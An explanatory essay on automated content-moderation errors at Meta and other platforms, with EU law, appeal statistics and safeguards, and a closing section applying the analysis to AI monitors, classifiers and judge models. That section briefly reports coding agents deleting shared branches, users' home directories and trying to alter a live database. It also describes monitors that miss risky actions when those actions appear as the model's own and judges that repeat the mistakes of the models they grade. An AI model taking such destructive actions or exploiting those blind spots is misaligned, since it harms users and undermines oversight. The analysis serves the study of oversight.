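Meta said in March 2026 that people make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts, but many users describe something different. In ABC7 News' *7 On Your Side helps restore Facebook, Instagram accounts*, a user named Urbina, whom Meta had accused of child sexual exploitation, says Meta rejected the appeal in less than a minute. Meta restored the account after the station asked about it. CP24's *Canadian says Meta won't let her talk to a human* (2026) reports that a Toronto woman could reach only AI chatbots after Meta closed her accounts.

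Another user told the Oversight Board that Meta had restored their Facebook account and confirmed that its software had wrongly flagged an old post. Their linked Instagram account stayed disabled, with no option to appeal. The user paid for Meta Verified, a subscription that includes customer support, but the support agents said they could not start a review.

Meta's statement and these accounts could all be accurate. The "final decision" might come at a later stage that some users never reach, or a person might approve refusals in bulk after software has recommended them. Some of the complaints also predate the statement, though not the Toronto case, which CP24 reported in September 2026.

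The number of appeals doesn't rule out human review. The 11.9 million appeals over Instagram accounts in the EU in the first half of 2025 averaged about 66,000 a day. At two minutes each, 275 people working eight hours a day could decide them all. Meta would need several times as many reviewers to cover Facebook and the rest of the world, and still more if they spent ten minutes on each serious accusation. A company of its size could afford that.

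The speed of Urbina's refusal is stronger evidence. A person would struggle to open a case, look at the account and reach a decision in under a minute, so software probably made the decision. Meta could settle the question by publishing how many refusals were decided by people and how long they spent on each case.

### The EU's rule against fully automated complaint decisions

In the European Union, it may be illegal for a platform to reject an appeal using only software. Article 20 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) gives users at least six months to complain to a platform about a removal or suspension, free of charge. Software can make the original decision, but qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and platforms may not make those decisions "solely on the basis of automated means". Small companies are generally exempt.

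The Act doesn't specify how closely a person must look at each complaint. A moderator who reads every case would clearly meet the requirement, but it would be harder to defend one who approved 500 recommended refusals with one click. The Act also doesn't require the reviewer to have evidence that the software lacked, so a platform could comply and still repeat many of the software's mistakes.

The European Commission, which enforces the Act against the largest platforms, has begun to address this weakness. In October 2025, it preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram did not let users add explanations or evidence to their appeals. Meta then offered to change its systems for reporting content and handling complaints. According to *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA*, these commitments became legally binding on 30 November 2026, and Meta has four months to carry them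 out.

Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* ("Meta makes superficial improvements"), writes that the commitments spared Meta a possible fine but did not solve the problem of unjustified account bans. That seems right so far, because an easier complaint form helps only if the reviewer considers what the user writes. The Commission's first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned verification badges, advertising records and researchers' access to data, so it didn't test the rule on automated complaint decisions.

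### Independent dispute bodies

EU users who lose a complaint can take it to an independent dispute body under Article 21 of the Act. There are eleven of these bodies, according to *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026). All are currently free for users, and the platform pays regardless of who wins.

Sullivan and colleagues argue that this arrangement rewards the number of disputes rather than the quality of the decisions. A body that earns a fee for each case has a reason to attract more cases, and it could do that by siding with users more often. This doesn't show that any of these bodies has done so, but it is a reason to audit their decisions as well as the platforms'.

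Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin received nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025. Its *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) counts 43,000 disputes between October 2025 and September 2026. The centre has more than doubled its review team in recent months and cut its average turnaround by two weeks.

The volume is still tiny compared with that of the platforms' own complaint systems. eucrim, a European law journal, reports that users have contested 165 million moderation decisions with platforms under the Act and that platforms reversed nearly 50 million of them. If a sudden fault affected a million users and 1% of them went to the Appeals Centre, the Centre would receive 10,000 disputes, almost a quarter of its latest annual caseload.

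These bodies have their own reviewers but depend on platforms for evidence. The Appeals Centre asked Google for more than 850 pieces of content in the year to September 2026 and received two. The centre says Meta has shared somewhat more in disputes over account suspensions, but that users often can't get a meaningful outcome from any platform.

Users who win may still get no remedy, because the centre's decisions aren't binding. RTÉ, Ireland's public broadcaster, reports that Meta had implemented about half of the decisions it had responded to by the end of August 2025. The centre said in its latest report that it is still unclear how far platforms carry out decisions in users' favour.

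### What overturn rates can show

Reviewers in the EU have overturned very different shares of the decisions that reached them.

| Who reviewed the decisions | Period | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms themselves | About the first two years of the DSA | about 30% |
| Dispute bodies, for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok | January–June 2025 | 52% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, where it could see the content | April 2025–March 2026 | 59% |
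| Appeals Centre Europe, where it could see the content | October 2025–September 2026 | 74% |

eucrim reported the figures in the first two rows, and Stieffatre, writing for Agence Europe, dates the 52% to the first half of 2025. Like Meta's overturn rates, these percentages cover only challenged decisions, so none of them is an overall error rate. The dispute bodies' cases are even more selective, because they normally come from users who persisted after an earlier refusal.

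Appeals Centre Europe's overturn rate also combines false positives and false negatives, because the centre accepts disputes about harmful posts that a platform has left up as well as disputes about removals and suspensions.

A change in the mix of cases could explain the rise from 59% to 74%. Fraud and scams were the largest category of eligible disputes between April and September 2026. As a hypothetical example, the centre might overturn 90% of decisions about scams and 50% of all others. If scams then grew from 20% to 60% of its cases, its overall overturn rate would rise from 58% to 74%, even though platforms had become no worse at handling either kind.

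Missing evidence can change the rate even more. RTÉ reports that Appeals Centre Europe issued more than 10,000 decisions in the year to March 2026 but could review the content in only about 3,000 of them. It disagreed with the platform in 59% of those, or about 1,770. If it had decided the other 7,000 in the user's favour by default because the platform supplied nothing, its overall rate of disagreement would have been about 88%. The rate of over 75% in the centre's first report included decisions made without the content, so it can't be compared with the later 74%.

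A low overturn rate can also mean that the appeals process is missing mistakes. Imagine two platforms that each receive 1,000 appeals, 500 of them from innocent users. The first platform's independent reviewers restore 475 accounts, for an overturn rate of 47.5%. The second platform sends appeals back to the model that made the mistakes and restores 50, for a rate of 5%. A regulator who treated the overturn rate as an error rate would praise the second platform, even though it left 450 innocent users banned, compared with 25 on the first.

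In spring 2020, the share of YouTube removals that creators appealed barely changed, but the overturn rate doubled. A real rise in mistakes, which YouTube had predicted, is therefore a more likely explanation than a wave of appeals from people with stronger cases. The comparison with earlier periods is imperfect because creators had less reason to appeal when a removal carried no strike.

Even so, the appeal figures leave the number of mistakes very uncertain. The 161,000 reinstated videos were 1.4% of removals in that quarter. If half of all removals had been wrong, as half of the appealed ones were, there would have been about 5.7 million mistakes. The true number probably lies between 161,000 and 5.7 million.

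Michigan's review gives a much better estimate of the error rate because the state rechecked its fraud findings without waiting for people to appeal. The review therefore included people who had missed the deadline or never seen the accusation, whose cases would not be counted in any overturn rate.

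## How platforms can detect and contain a surge of errors

Appeals start only after someone has lost a post or an account. A platform can catch many faults earlier by testing a model before it acts and monitoring its decisions afterwards, and can repair much of the damage without waiting for each person to appeal. Most of the public evidence about these safeguards comes from Meta, which has described several in its replies to the Oversight Board.

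### Testing a model before it can penalise anyone

The safest first test is to run a new model beside the old one, with both judging the same posts but only the old model's decisions taking effect. Suppose that out of a million posts a day, the new model would remove 3,000 that the old one leaves up. If people check 400 of those and find 240 harmless, the new model would wrongly remove about 1,800 posts a day that currently stay up. Meta takes a similar step with its new tools.

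A silent test applies no penalties, so it can't reveal a bug in the code that applies them, such as the one at Discord. If people check only the cases where the old and new models disagree, they also miss the mistakes that both make. The test takes computing time and staff time, and if the new model is better, more violations stay up until it replaces the old one.

The platform can then let the new model decide a small share of cases, which tests the penalties and appeals as well. If a fault would wrongly ban 100,000 people on the first day of a full release, a release to 1% of accounts would wrongly ban about 1,000. But a small release includes few rare cases. If it covers 10,000 posts a day and one post in 5,000 is in a particular language, the platform sees only about two posts a day in that language. A staged release also doesn't protect against a later bad update unless the platform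 stages that update too.

Meta (2023) ran a ten-language trial of a new system for ranking possible mistakes before using it worldwide, and reviewers reversed several times as many wrongful removals. Later that year, Meta (2023) piloted an updated ranking model against its existing ones before launching it globally. Both tools find likely mistakes for people to review, so these tests are only indirect evidence of how Meta releases the models that remove posts.

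### Penalties that leave time for a correction

A platform can limit the harm from errors its checks miss by starting with penalties it can undo. A temporary suspension stops an abuser as quickly as a permanent ban, but it preserves the photos and contacts of anyone suspended by mistake. A suspended shop still loses orders, though, and the platform has to pay for reviews to decide which suspensions to lift.

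Meta has made some of its penalties milder. In 2023, after testing the change globally, it began restricting Facebook users from posting at their seventh strike instead of their second. In late 2024, it introduced a short course that clears a user's first violation if the violation is less serious. Users can take the course again if they go a year without another violation.

These changes help most when mistakes are scattered. A fault that removes seven of someone's old posts in one afternoon would use up the whole allowance of strikes. A platform could prevent that by counting removals with the same cause as a single strike. Meta also expected its 2023 change to get persistent violators' accounts disabled sooner, which would be worse for someone whose posts the software keeps misclassifying.

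### Limits that halt enforcement

Once a model is in use, a limit on penalties can stop a fault before anyone understands it. Suppose a model normally bans 10,000 accounts a day under one rule, and a fault adds 50,000 wrongful bans a day. A daily limit of 15,000 bans would halt the model after six hours, by which time it would have wrongly banned 12,500 accounts. An hourly limit of 1,000 would halt it after 24 minutes and about 830 wrongful bans.

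The drawback is that a real attack looks the same as a surge of errors. A spammer who creates 100,000 accounts would push the number of bans over the limit, and might do so deliberately to switch enforcement off. A platform can reduce this risk by halting only the most serious penalties. During a halt on bans, for example, it could still slow suspicious accounts down and hold their posts for review.

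### What a daily audit can and can't detect

Unlike a limit, which responds to the number of penalties, an audit measures how many were wrong. Suppose staff recheck 400 randomly chosen removals a day, and 10% of removals are normally wrong. They would expect to find 40 mistakes a day. The standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 400), or 1.5 percentage points (six removals), so on most days they would find between 28 and 52. If the wrongful share doubled to 20%, they would find about 80 and notice the fault on the first day. An alarm set at 59 mistakes would go off by chance less than once a year.

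If two people label each removal and take three minutes each, this audit needs 40 hours of work a day, or about five full-time staff. Meta already labels random samples to estimate precision, but its description of the method omits the sample size and how often staff take samples. Outsiders therefore can't tell how quickly Meta would notice a fault this way.

Smaller faults are much harder to see. The table assumes that a platform normally removes 250,000 items a day, 25,000 of them wrongly.

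| Extra wrongful removals a day | Increase in total removals | Mistakes expected among 400 checked |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 40 |
| 100 | 0.04% | about 40 |
| 2,500 | 1% | about 44 |
| 25,000 | 10% | about 73 |

In the last row, the number of wrongful removals doubles, but their share of all removals rises only to 18% because the total grows too. The fault in the third row would take nearly four weeks of samples to detect. An audit like this would have clearly shown the bug that Meta disclosed in March 2026, which more than doubled false positives, if it had lasted a day. In an hour, the bug would have added only about 1,000 wrongful removals on this platform, too few to show up in a daily sample.

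A fault that hits about a hundred accounts a day, roughly the scale of Discord's, doesn't noticeably change the total number of actions or the audit results. The platform can see it only by counting actions separately for each rule, reference image and model version. If all hundred cases come from one reference image that normally produces two matches a day, the count for that image rises about fiftyfold. If they come from a rule that normally leads to 200 bans a day, the count for that rule rises by half, which is about seven times the usual random variation.

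Such detailed counting creates many false alarms. If a platform has 100,000 images in its banks and each image's alarm goes off by chance once in a thousand days, it would get about 100 false alarms every day. The platform could require a much larger jump, or a second sign such as successful appeals, before pausing anything. Even then, an image that never belonged in the bank has no normal count to compare with.

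### Meta's changes to its matching banks

After the Colombian police cartoon case, the Oversight Board asked Meta to recheck disputed images in its matching banks, set time limits for removing those added by mistake, and publish error rates. Meta partly agreed to the first two requests and refused the third.

Meta's formal response, *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, describes several tools. An "appeals circuit breaker" pauses enforcement against a group of matching posts after a small number of successful appeals, if the success rate is high enough. Staff can then recheck the image and, if it is harmless, move it to an "ignore" bank so that the software doesn't remove it again. For some established banks, teams pick out images with high appeal rates within 48 hours. Meta was also in the early stages of testing a "hygiene sweep", which uses appeals to look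 for patterns in the causes of false positives.

The circuit breaker works faster when more people appeal. Suppose a banked image wrongly removes 50 posts a day, and the breaker needs ten successful appeals. If 10% of affected users appeal and every appeal succeeds, the breaker pauses enforcement after two days and 100 removals. If only 1% appeal, it takes 20 days and 1,000 removals. If the reviewers repeat the original mistake, the appeals fail and the breaker never pauses enforcement.

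Meta has a newer safeguard that doesn't depend on appeals. In its report on the second half of 2025, the company said it pauses enforcement when an image in a bank produces an unusually high volume of matches. Reviewers then check the image, and if they don't finish within a target time, enforcement against that image stays off permanently.

This default is sensible for an image like the cartoon, because reviewers are most likely to fall behind during a surge, and their delay no longer causes wrongful removals. It is riskier for a video of a terrorist attack, which also produces a sudden jump in matches when the platform most needs to remove it. Meta gave the Board its guidance in confidence, and the public summary doesn't include the trigger level, the target time or any exceptions. The safeguard would also miss an image that causes five wrongful removals a day, because matches would never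 jump. Those removals would add up to about 1,800 in a year, so the circuit breaker has a better chance of catching the image.

Meta took years to make these changes, which the Board recommended in September 2022. In early 2023, Meta was running small-scale tests of ways to remove wrong entries. It marked the first recommendation as complete that November, after setting up a working group to standardise how its teams manage the banks, but didn't complete the second until the latter half of 2025. The Board has since asked for similar alerts about symbols that Meta associates with dangerous organisations, where one mistake could affect many different images. Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations* listed that request as under assessment in June 2026.

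Meta refused to publish error rates for its banks because a bank's rate could be misleading on its own, since a later step can correct an earlier mistake. That is a good reason to publish the final outcomes as well, but not to withhold the rates. Without the rates, nobody outside Meta can check whether the circuit breaker and the pauses have reduced wrongful removals.

### Reversing all the decisions with the same cause

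Stopping a fault doesn't help the people it has already affected. To find them, a platform needs a record of what caused each penalty, including any earlier decision it depended on. Staff can then find all penalties with the same cause and reverse them together, along with the resulting strikes and linked bans. They can also correct the labels before the next model is trained on them.

Reversing removals by cause is fairly simple when a matching bank contains a wrong image, because nearly every removal based on that image was a mistake. If the image caused 20,000 removals and users appealed 1% of them, appeals would restore at most 200 posts, while reversal by cause could restore all 20,000. Meta did something similar when it restored the remaining copies of the cartoon, but only after the Board had taken up the case.

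A faulty model is harder to deal with, because many of its decisions were correct. Suppose it removed 300,000 posts, 30,000 of them wrongly. Reversing every removal would bring back 270,000 violations. The platform could instead run a corrected model on all 300,000 and restore the posts it clears. If that model misclassifies 5% of harmless posts and 5% of violations, the platform would restore 28,500 harmless posts, but also 13,500 violations. People could check the posts removed for the most serious violations before the platform restores anything.

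The main costs are keeping detailed records and storing removed content. A platform that permanently deletes removed posts after a month can't restore them if it later discovers that they were removed by mistake.

### Independent people and second models

A platform can also reduce its dependence on a single model. For example, people could judge a random 1% of cases without seeing the model's verdict. If they suddenly started to disagree with the model about one type of post, the platform would have an early warning. A platform that makes a million decisions a day would need 10,000 of these reviews daily, or about 63 full-time staff at three minutes per review.

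Independence also matters in appeals. In June 2026, Meta was still assessing the Board's request to stop reviewers from hearing appeals against their own decisions.

Platforms can also divide the cases between two models. In the earlier example of a million decisions a month, one model with a 1% error rate made 10,000 errors on average, with a standard deviation of about 9,950. If two equally accurate models with independent faults each decided half the cases, the average would stay the same and the standard deviation would fall to about 7,040.

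That benefit shrinks quickly if the second model is weaker. If it had a 2% error rate on its half, the platform would average 15,000 errors a month, 5,000 more than with the first model alone, and the standard deviation would fall only to about 8,600. Real models share many mistakes, so the standard deviation would probably fall even less. Two people with identical posts could also get different results because different models judged them.

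A weaker model is more useful as a check than as a replacement. If the platform acts only when both models agree, the weaker model can't add wrongful bans. Requiring agreement lets more violators stay, so the platform could require it only for permanent bans, or only when the first model's daily count jumps. Everyone would then face the same procedure, which resolves much of the objection about unequal treatment.

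### Lotteries for close decisions

Randomness can also stop many decision-makers from rejecting the same people. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) builds on the philosopher John Broome's argument that several people can have a claim to something scarce. Suppose two patients need the same kidney, and one would have a 51% chance of surviving with it and the other a 49% chance. Always choosing the first patient gives the second no chance of getting the kidney, despite an almost equal claim. A weighted lottery gives both a chance, with better odds for the patient with the stronger claim.

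A lottery between patients with survival chances of 99% and 1% would be much harder to defend. Jain and colleagues therefore also propose randomising only near the cut-off. If an employer had 250 interviews for 1,000 applicants, the top 125 applicants would get one automatically, and the next 250 would enter a weighted lottery for the remaining 125. In one set of simulations, a lottery like this reduced the expected share of successful choices by 2%. With more than two decision-makers, it reduced the share of people whom every decision-maker rejected by over 20%.

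They also tested lotteries on Swiss unemployment records, where the aim was to offer help to people who would otherwise be out of work for at least a year. Randomising near the cut-off lowered the share of correct choices by 0.8%. A more selective method used 11 models, each trained on a random half of the training data. People whom all 11 models selected got help automatically, and the others' odds rose with the number of models that selected them. For one type of model, this method lowered the share of correct choices by 0.2 percentage points, compared with 0.6 for an equally large lottery near the cut-off.

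One objection to a lottery is that it will sometimes pass over the better candidate and treat two similar people differently. Jain and colleagues reply that the loss of accuracy may be smaller than it appears, because a model can't reliably tell closely matched candidates apart. A fixed ranking also treats similar people differently, and if everyone uses it, the same person loses each time. They don't consider ordinary human inconsistency a good substitute for a lottery, because prejudice can concentrate human errors on marginalised groups.

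The reply is convincing for allocating jobs and kidneys but much weaker for imposing penalties. Jain and colleagues themselves exclude criminal justice, because a court has to judge each defendant separately rather than compare them. Platform bans are similar. Accounts aren't scarce, and an innocent user has a claim to keep one whatever anyone else has done, so a platform shouldn't draw lots to decide whom to ban.

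A lottery could help platforms allocate reviewers' scarce time. Suppose staff can check 10,000 of 40,000 borderline removals a day. If they always check the cases a model ranks as most likely to be mistakes, they may never see the kinds of mistake the model ranks low. A weighted lottery would give every case some chance of review. Because the platform would know the odds for each case, it could also estimate how many mistakes its reviewers were missing.

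### Training models that fail on different people

The theoretical paper *Monoculture Robust Learning* examines whether developers can use one dataset to train several accurate models that rarely all fail on the same person. Its main result concerns k models trained on the same data with different random seeds. The training method must meet two conditions. Its chance of misjudging the person, q, has to be below one half. It must also be stable, meaning that with the same seed it would usually reach the same verdict about that person from a different sample of data. If s is the chance that two samples lead to different verdicts, the chance that all k models are wrong is at most:

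(2q + √s)ᵏ

This limit holds with probability at least 1 − √s over the choice of dataset. If q is 5% and s is 1%, the limit is 4% for two models, 0.8% for three and about 0.03% for five, and it holds for at least 90% of datasets. Stability increases diversity because a person's result then depends mainly on the seed, so each new seed gives that person another chance of a correct verdict.

The drawback is the amount of data required, which grows roughly with 1/s², so an s of 1% could multiply it by something like 10,000. Developers can usually do better by splitting a larger dataset into k separate parts and training one model on each. This takes only k times as much data, and if each model has a chance q of being wrong, the chance that all of them are wrong falls to qᵏ. For three models with a 5% chance of error each, that is about 0.01%.

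Neither method can make up for missing information. Suppose one user in 10,000 belongs to a small group, and the models share a dataset of 10,000 people. The dataset has a 37% chance of including nobody from that group, in which case every model may misjudge the group's members. Reducing that chance to 1% would take a dataset of about 46,000 people.

The theory covers yes-or-no decisions with a definite right answer, and nobody has yet shown how well it works for content moderation. Models that share a pre-trained base can also share its weaknesses. Suppose models built on half of the available bases misjudge 10% of someone's posts, and models built on the other half misjudge none. On average, two models with independently chosen bases would both misjudge the same 0.25% of that person's posts, but two models with the same base would both misjudge the same 0.5%.

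## What this means for AI systems that oversee other AI systems

AI developers use models to supervise other models. Classifiers screen users' requests, judge models grade answers, and monitors watch agents (models that carry out tasks such as editing code). Here too, one model can make millions of decisions, and its errors are correlated.

The closest parallel with content moderation is Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI developer Anthropic. It can ask its user to approve each action, which leaves the decisions to many separate people. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a classifier now checks each action by default on individual and team plans. Mistakes can be serious. Anthropic has recorded its own agents deleting branches of shared code after misreading an instruction, and trying to alter a live database.

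A fault in a classifier that oversees other AI systems could block harmless actions for every user at once, much like a mass ban. It could also let through one kind of harmful action wherever that action occurs. Users notice false alarms quickly because their work stops, but a blind spot can last for months because it doesn't interrupt anyone's work.

Suppose agents attempt 10,000 harmful actions a month and the classifier misses 500. If the misses are scattered across different kinds of action, the classifier still catches most attempts of every kind, and staff can learn from the alerts what to look for. If the 500 misses are all the attempts of one kind, staff get no alerts that could reveal the problem.

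### False alarms from Anthropic's safety classifiers

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that look for dangerous requests, including some about cybersecurity and biology. When a classifier flags a request, a less capable Claude model answers it instead. Anthropic said at the launch that the classifiers would sometimes flag harmless requests, but that the safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

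Many of these false alarms were deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably benign requests that the classifiers block so that fewer harmful ones get through. The margin for Fable 5 was much larger than for any earlier model. Anthropic suspended the model in June because of US export controls and brought it back on 1 July with a new cybersecurity classifier. The new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic gave no figure for the increase.

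At first, the classifiers blocked almost every biology request. The alternative, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. Staff then rewrote the rules to allow more benign uses, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology requests sent to the weaker model fell by about 85%. If the new classifier still catches everything it should, at least 85% of the earlier flags were on requests Anthropic now considers acceptable. Most of those flags were probably not classifier errors, since the original rules were meant to be broad.

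Such flags can be spread unevenly even though the average is under 5%. If 4% of sessions concern biology and a classifier flags all of those and no others, the average is 4%, but a biology student gets the weaker model every time. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that on one benchmark, ProgramBench, independent testers had 100% of their prompts sent to the weaker model.

A flag of this kind does less harm than a wrongful ban because the user still gets an answer. Other developers' safeguards can be stricter. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns that the company may temporarily limit access to a model while it reviews suspicious activity, and that this may occasionally affect legitimate security research.

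### Judges that repeat the mistakes they grade

A judge model without an answer key has to rely on the answer it would have given. If it makes the same mistake as the model it is grading, it marks the mistake as correct.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues measured this effect on exam questions. They used the most accurate model from each company as a judge, scored the other models against its answers, and compared those scores with the models' true scores. Each judge overrated models that were less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, and underrated models that were more accurate. The table shows why, using invented results for a judge that gets 80 out of 100 questions right.

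| Model being graded | Truly right | Right answers marked wrong | Wrong answers marked right | Score from the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker, from another company | 60 | 5 | 9 | 64 |
| Weaker, from the judge's company | 60 | 5 | 13 | 68 |
| Stronger | 90 | 12 | 5 | 83 |

The last row matters most for oversight. A stronger model loses marks for correct answers to questions the judge gets wrong. If a developer uses the scores as training rewards, the model could learn to repeat the judge's mistakes. Kim and colleagues advise checking each pair of judge and model against questions with known answers.

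Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether judges favour similar models in general, and not only relatives. Two very accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the researchers devised a measure of similarity, CAPA, that allows for accuracy:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

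Observed agreement is the chance that two models give the same answer if each chooses according to the probabilities it assigns to the options. Expected agreement is the same chance for two independent models of equal accuracy. Suppose two models each give the right option an average probability of 80% on questions with four options. Independent models would agree about 65% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3). If these two agree 75% of the time, κ is about 0.28. A κ of 0 means that two models agree no more often than independent models would, and the maximum is 1.

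Nine judges then assessed written answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions, without an answer key. The judges tended to give higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation arose because the more similar models were often also more accurate. With accuracy controlled for, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%.

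Similarity also matters when one model trains another. Goel and colleagues studied "weak-to-strong" training, in which a larger model learns from a smaller model's labels, some of them wrong. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, the larger model's accuracy rose on average from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the smaller model's 79.2%. The gain tended to be smaller when the two models were more alike (the correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after allowing for the gap in accuracy).

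The larger models didn't copy every mistake. When the smaller model was wrong but correct labels would have taught the larger one the right answer, the larger one was still right 71.9% of the time. This is somewhat reassuring about platforms that train classifiers on past decisions, though the models were small and the tasks were ordinary language tests. The findings are also correlational, and proving that similarity causes the bias would require making a model less similar to its judge without making it worse.

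### Panels of judges and second opinions

A developer could use several judges and trust them when they agree. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* tested panels of judges on pairs of responses with a known better choice, drawn from RewardBench, which covers a range of subjects, and PKU-SafeRLHF, which concerns safety. The table's correlations and effective numbers are for RewardBench.

| Panel | Error correlation | Effective number of judges | Majority vote right, RewardBench | Majority vote right, PKU-SafeRLHF |
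|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% | 68.0% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% | 67.3% |
| All eleven | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% | 71.3% |

The judges in the second row were each right 91–93% of the time on RewardBench, but they made mistakes together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Hard questions don't seem to be the main reason. When the researchers adjusted for difficulty based on the small models' mistakes, the correlation among the leading models barely changed on RewardBench and fell only slightly on PKU-SafeRLHF. Jo and colleagues warn that similar models can make their shared mistakes look like hard questions, but measuring difficulty with models outside the group partly addresses this problem.

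Adding the small models doubled the effective number of judges, but on RewardBench the three leading models still did better without them. The full panel came first on the safety comparisons, where the leading models had little advantage in accuracy, but it beat those three by only ten answers out of 300.

A developer worried mainly about missed harm could block an action if either of two monitors flagged it, rather than only if both did. Suppose each monitor misses 8% of 10,000 harmful actions. Both would miss the same 64 actions if their errors were independent, but about 480 if the errors had a correlation of 0.56. The second monitor also adds false alarms.

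Even unanimous verdicts from AI judges can be misleading. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation between their errors from 0.39 to 0.46. Kohli estimated that panels of people were about twice as independent, assuming that the people were interchangeable and that the majority view of 100 of them was the right answer.

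Letting a simple classifier settle the cases it is confident about and sending the rest to a language model saves money, but it adds little protection against the classifier's confident mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested this arrangement with two classifiers on 5,003 judgements of material such as essays and chatbot replies. The language models cost 16 to 357 times as much as the classifiers. When one classifier, Jev, was most confident and wrong, 96% of the language models' verdicts repeated its mistake, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. For the other classifier, the figures were 86.5% and 48%. Even with thresholds chosen in hindsight, the two-stage arrangement was at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge.

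### What judges see and what happens to their verdicts

A weaker judge can be more accurate than a stronger one if it has better evidence. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), the weakest judge with the source document scored 0.775 for balanced accuracy, while the best judge without it scored 0.587. Guessing scores 0.5. Michigan's staff may have been similarly limited by missing evidence when they checked fraud findings.

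How a developer presents an action also affects the monitor's verdict. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked models to assess risky or incorrect actions on four sets of coding and tool-use tasks. The models more often failed to report such an action when it appeared as their own previous turn in the conversation than when a user presented it in a new conversation. Telling a model it had produced the action did not by itself have this effect. Developers often test monitors on fixed examples, so a monitor can look more reliable in tests than it is when it checks its own work.

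AI judges can also favor the way models write. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked literature reviews written by people above those written by models. A Qwen model judging the same drafts rated the human ones 310 for overall usefulness and GPT-5.2's 2,490, on the Elo scale used for chess players. The judge and GPT-5.2 come from different companies, so a rule against using models to judge others from the same developer would not have prevented this. The judge was more reliable on the narrower question of whether a review covered the expected papers.

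Some apparent blind spots come from the software around the judge. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines an agent that handled customers' transactions, with a built-in judge meant to alert staff to problems. The alerts covered well under a quarter of the systematic problems that people found. The judge had detected most of the defects it seemed to miss, such as the agent losing track of earlier parts of the conversation. But it had no category for them, so it filed 113 of 114 under "brand voice", and the alert system didn't use the judge's categories. A better judge would not have fixed this, just as it would not have helped at Discord, where accounts stayed banned after staff cleared them.

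### Whether people pick up the models' errors

Human review adds less protection if the reviewers have already picked up the models' mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) looked for this among forecasters on Metaculus, a website where people estimate the chances of future events.

Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 questions whose outcomes were known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1–0.3 among people. That comparison may exaggerate the difference, because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who always answered 40% would have perfectly correlated errors, even if they had nothing else in common.

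Spiro then looked at 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards both the models' answers and what eventually happened. After Spiro allowed for the actual outcomes, each ten-point gap between the models' forecast and the crowd's earlier forecast was associated with a shift of only 0.23 points towards the models. The 95% range is −0.27 to 0.73, so the result is consistent with no influence or a modest one. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated.

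Metaculus users are also a poor guide to how much models influence other people. They were much more accurate than the models Spiro tested, which are now old, so they had little reason to defer to those models. A moderator who checks hundreds of a model's verdicts a day may be more easily influenced. A developer could measure this influence by showing the model's verdict to half of the reviewers and hiding it from the rest.

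### How far the comparison with content enforcement holds

Audits, staged releases and records of what caused each decision should help an AI developer with false alarms as much as they help a platform. Anthropic's change to its biology classifier resembles a reversal by cause, because it corrected the rules behind a whole class of flags without waiting for each user to complain. But the change helped only with later requests, so it came too late for someone who had needed an answer in June and received a weaker one.

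Reversing a decision is far less useful once it has allowed a harmful action. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files. Most often, the user had given the agent full access without automatic review, and the model mistakenly deleted the user's home directory while trying to define a temporary one. Meta could restore every copy of the Colombian cartoon, but deleted files are lost unless there is a backup, so the check has to come before the action.

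This also changes where the threshold should be. Suppose wrongly stopping a deletion wastes one minute of the user's time, and wrongly allowing one wastes 1,000 minutes. Stopping a deletion is then worthwhile whenever the chance of harm is above about 0.1%, even though nearly all the alarms would be false. The same reasoning supports Anthropic's wide safety margin where misuse could be catastrophic. It doesn't justify such a low threshold for account bans, where a false positive may itself be the serious harm.

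Missed harm is difficult to find by random audit because it is rare. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI's monitor checked tens of millions of records of its internal coding agents' work over five months. It raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, many of them from deliberate tests, and none at the highest level. Staff can review 1,000 alerts and count how many were justified. But if 20 million records contained 100 harmful cases the monitor missed, a random sample of 400 would have a 0.2% chance of including even one.

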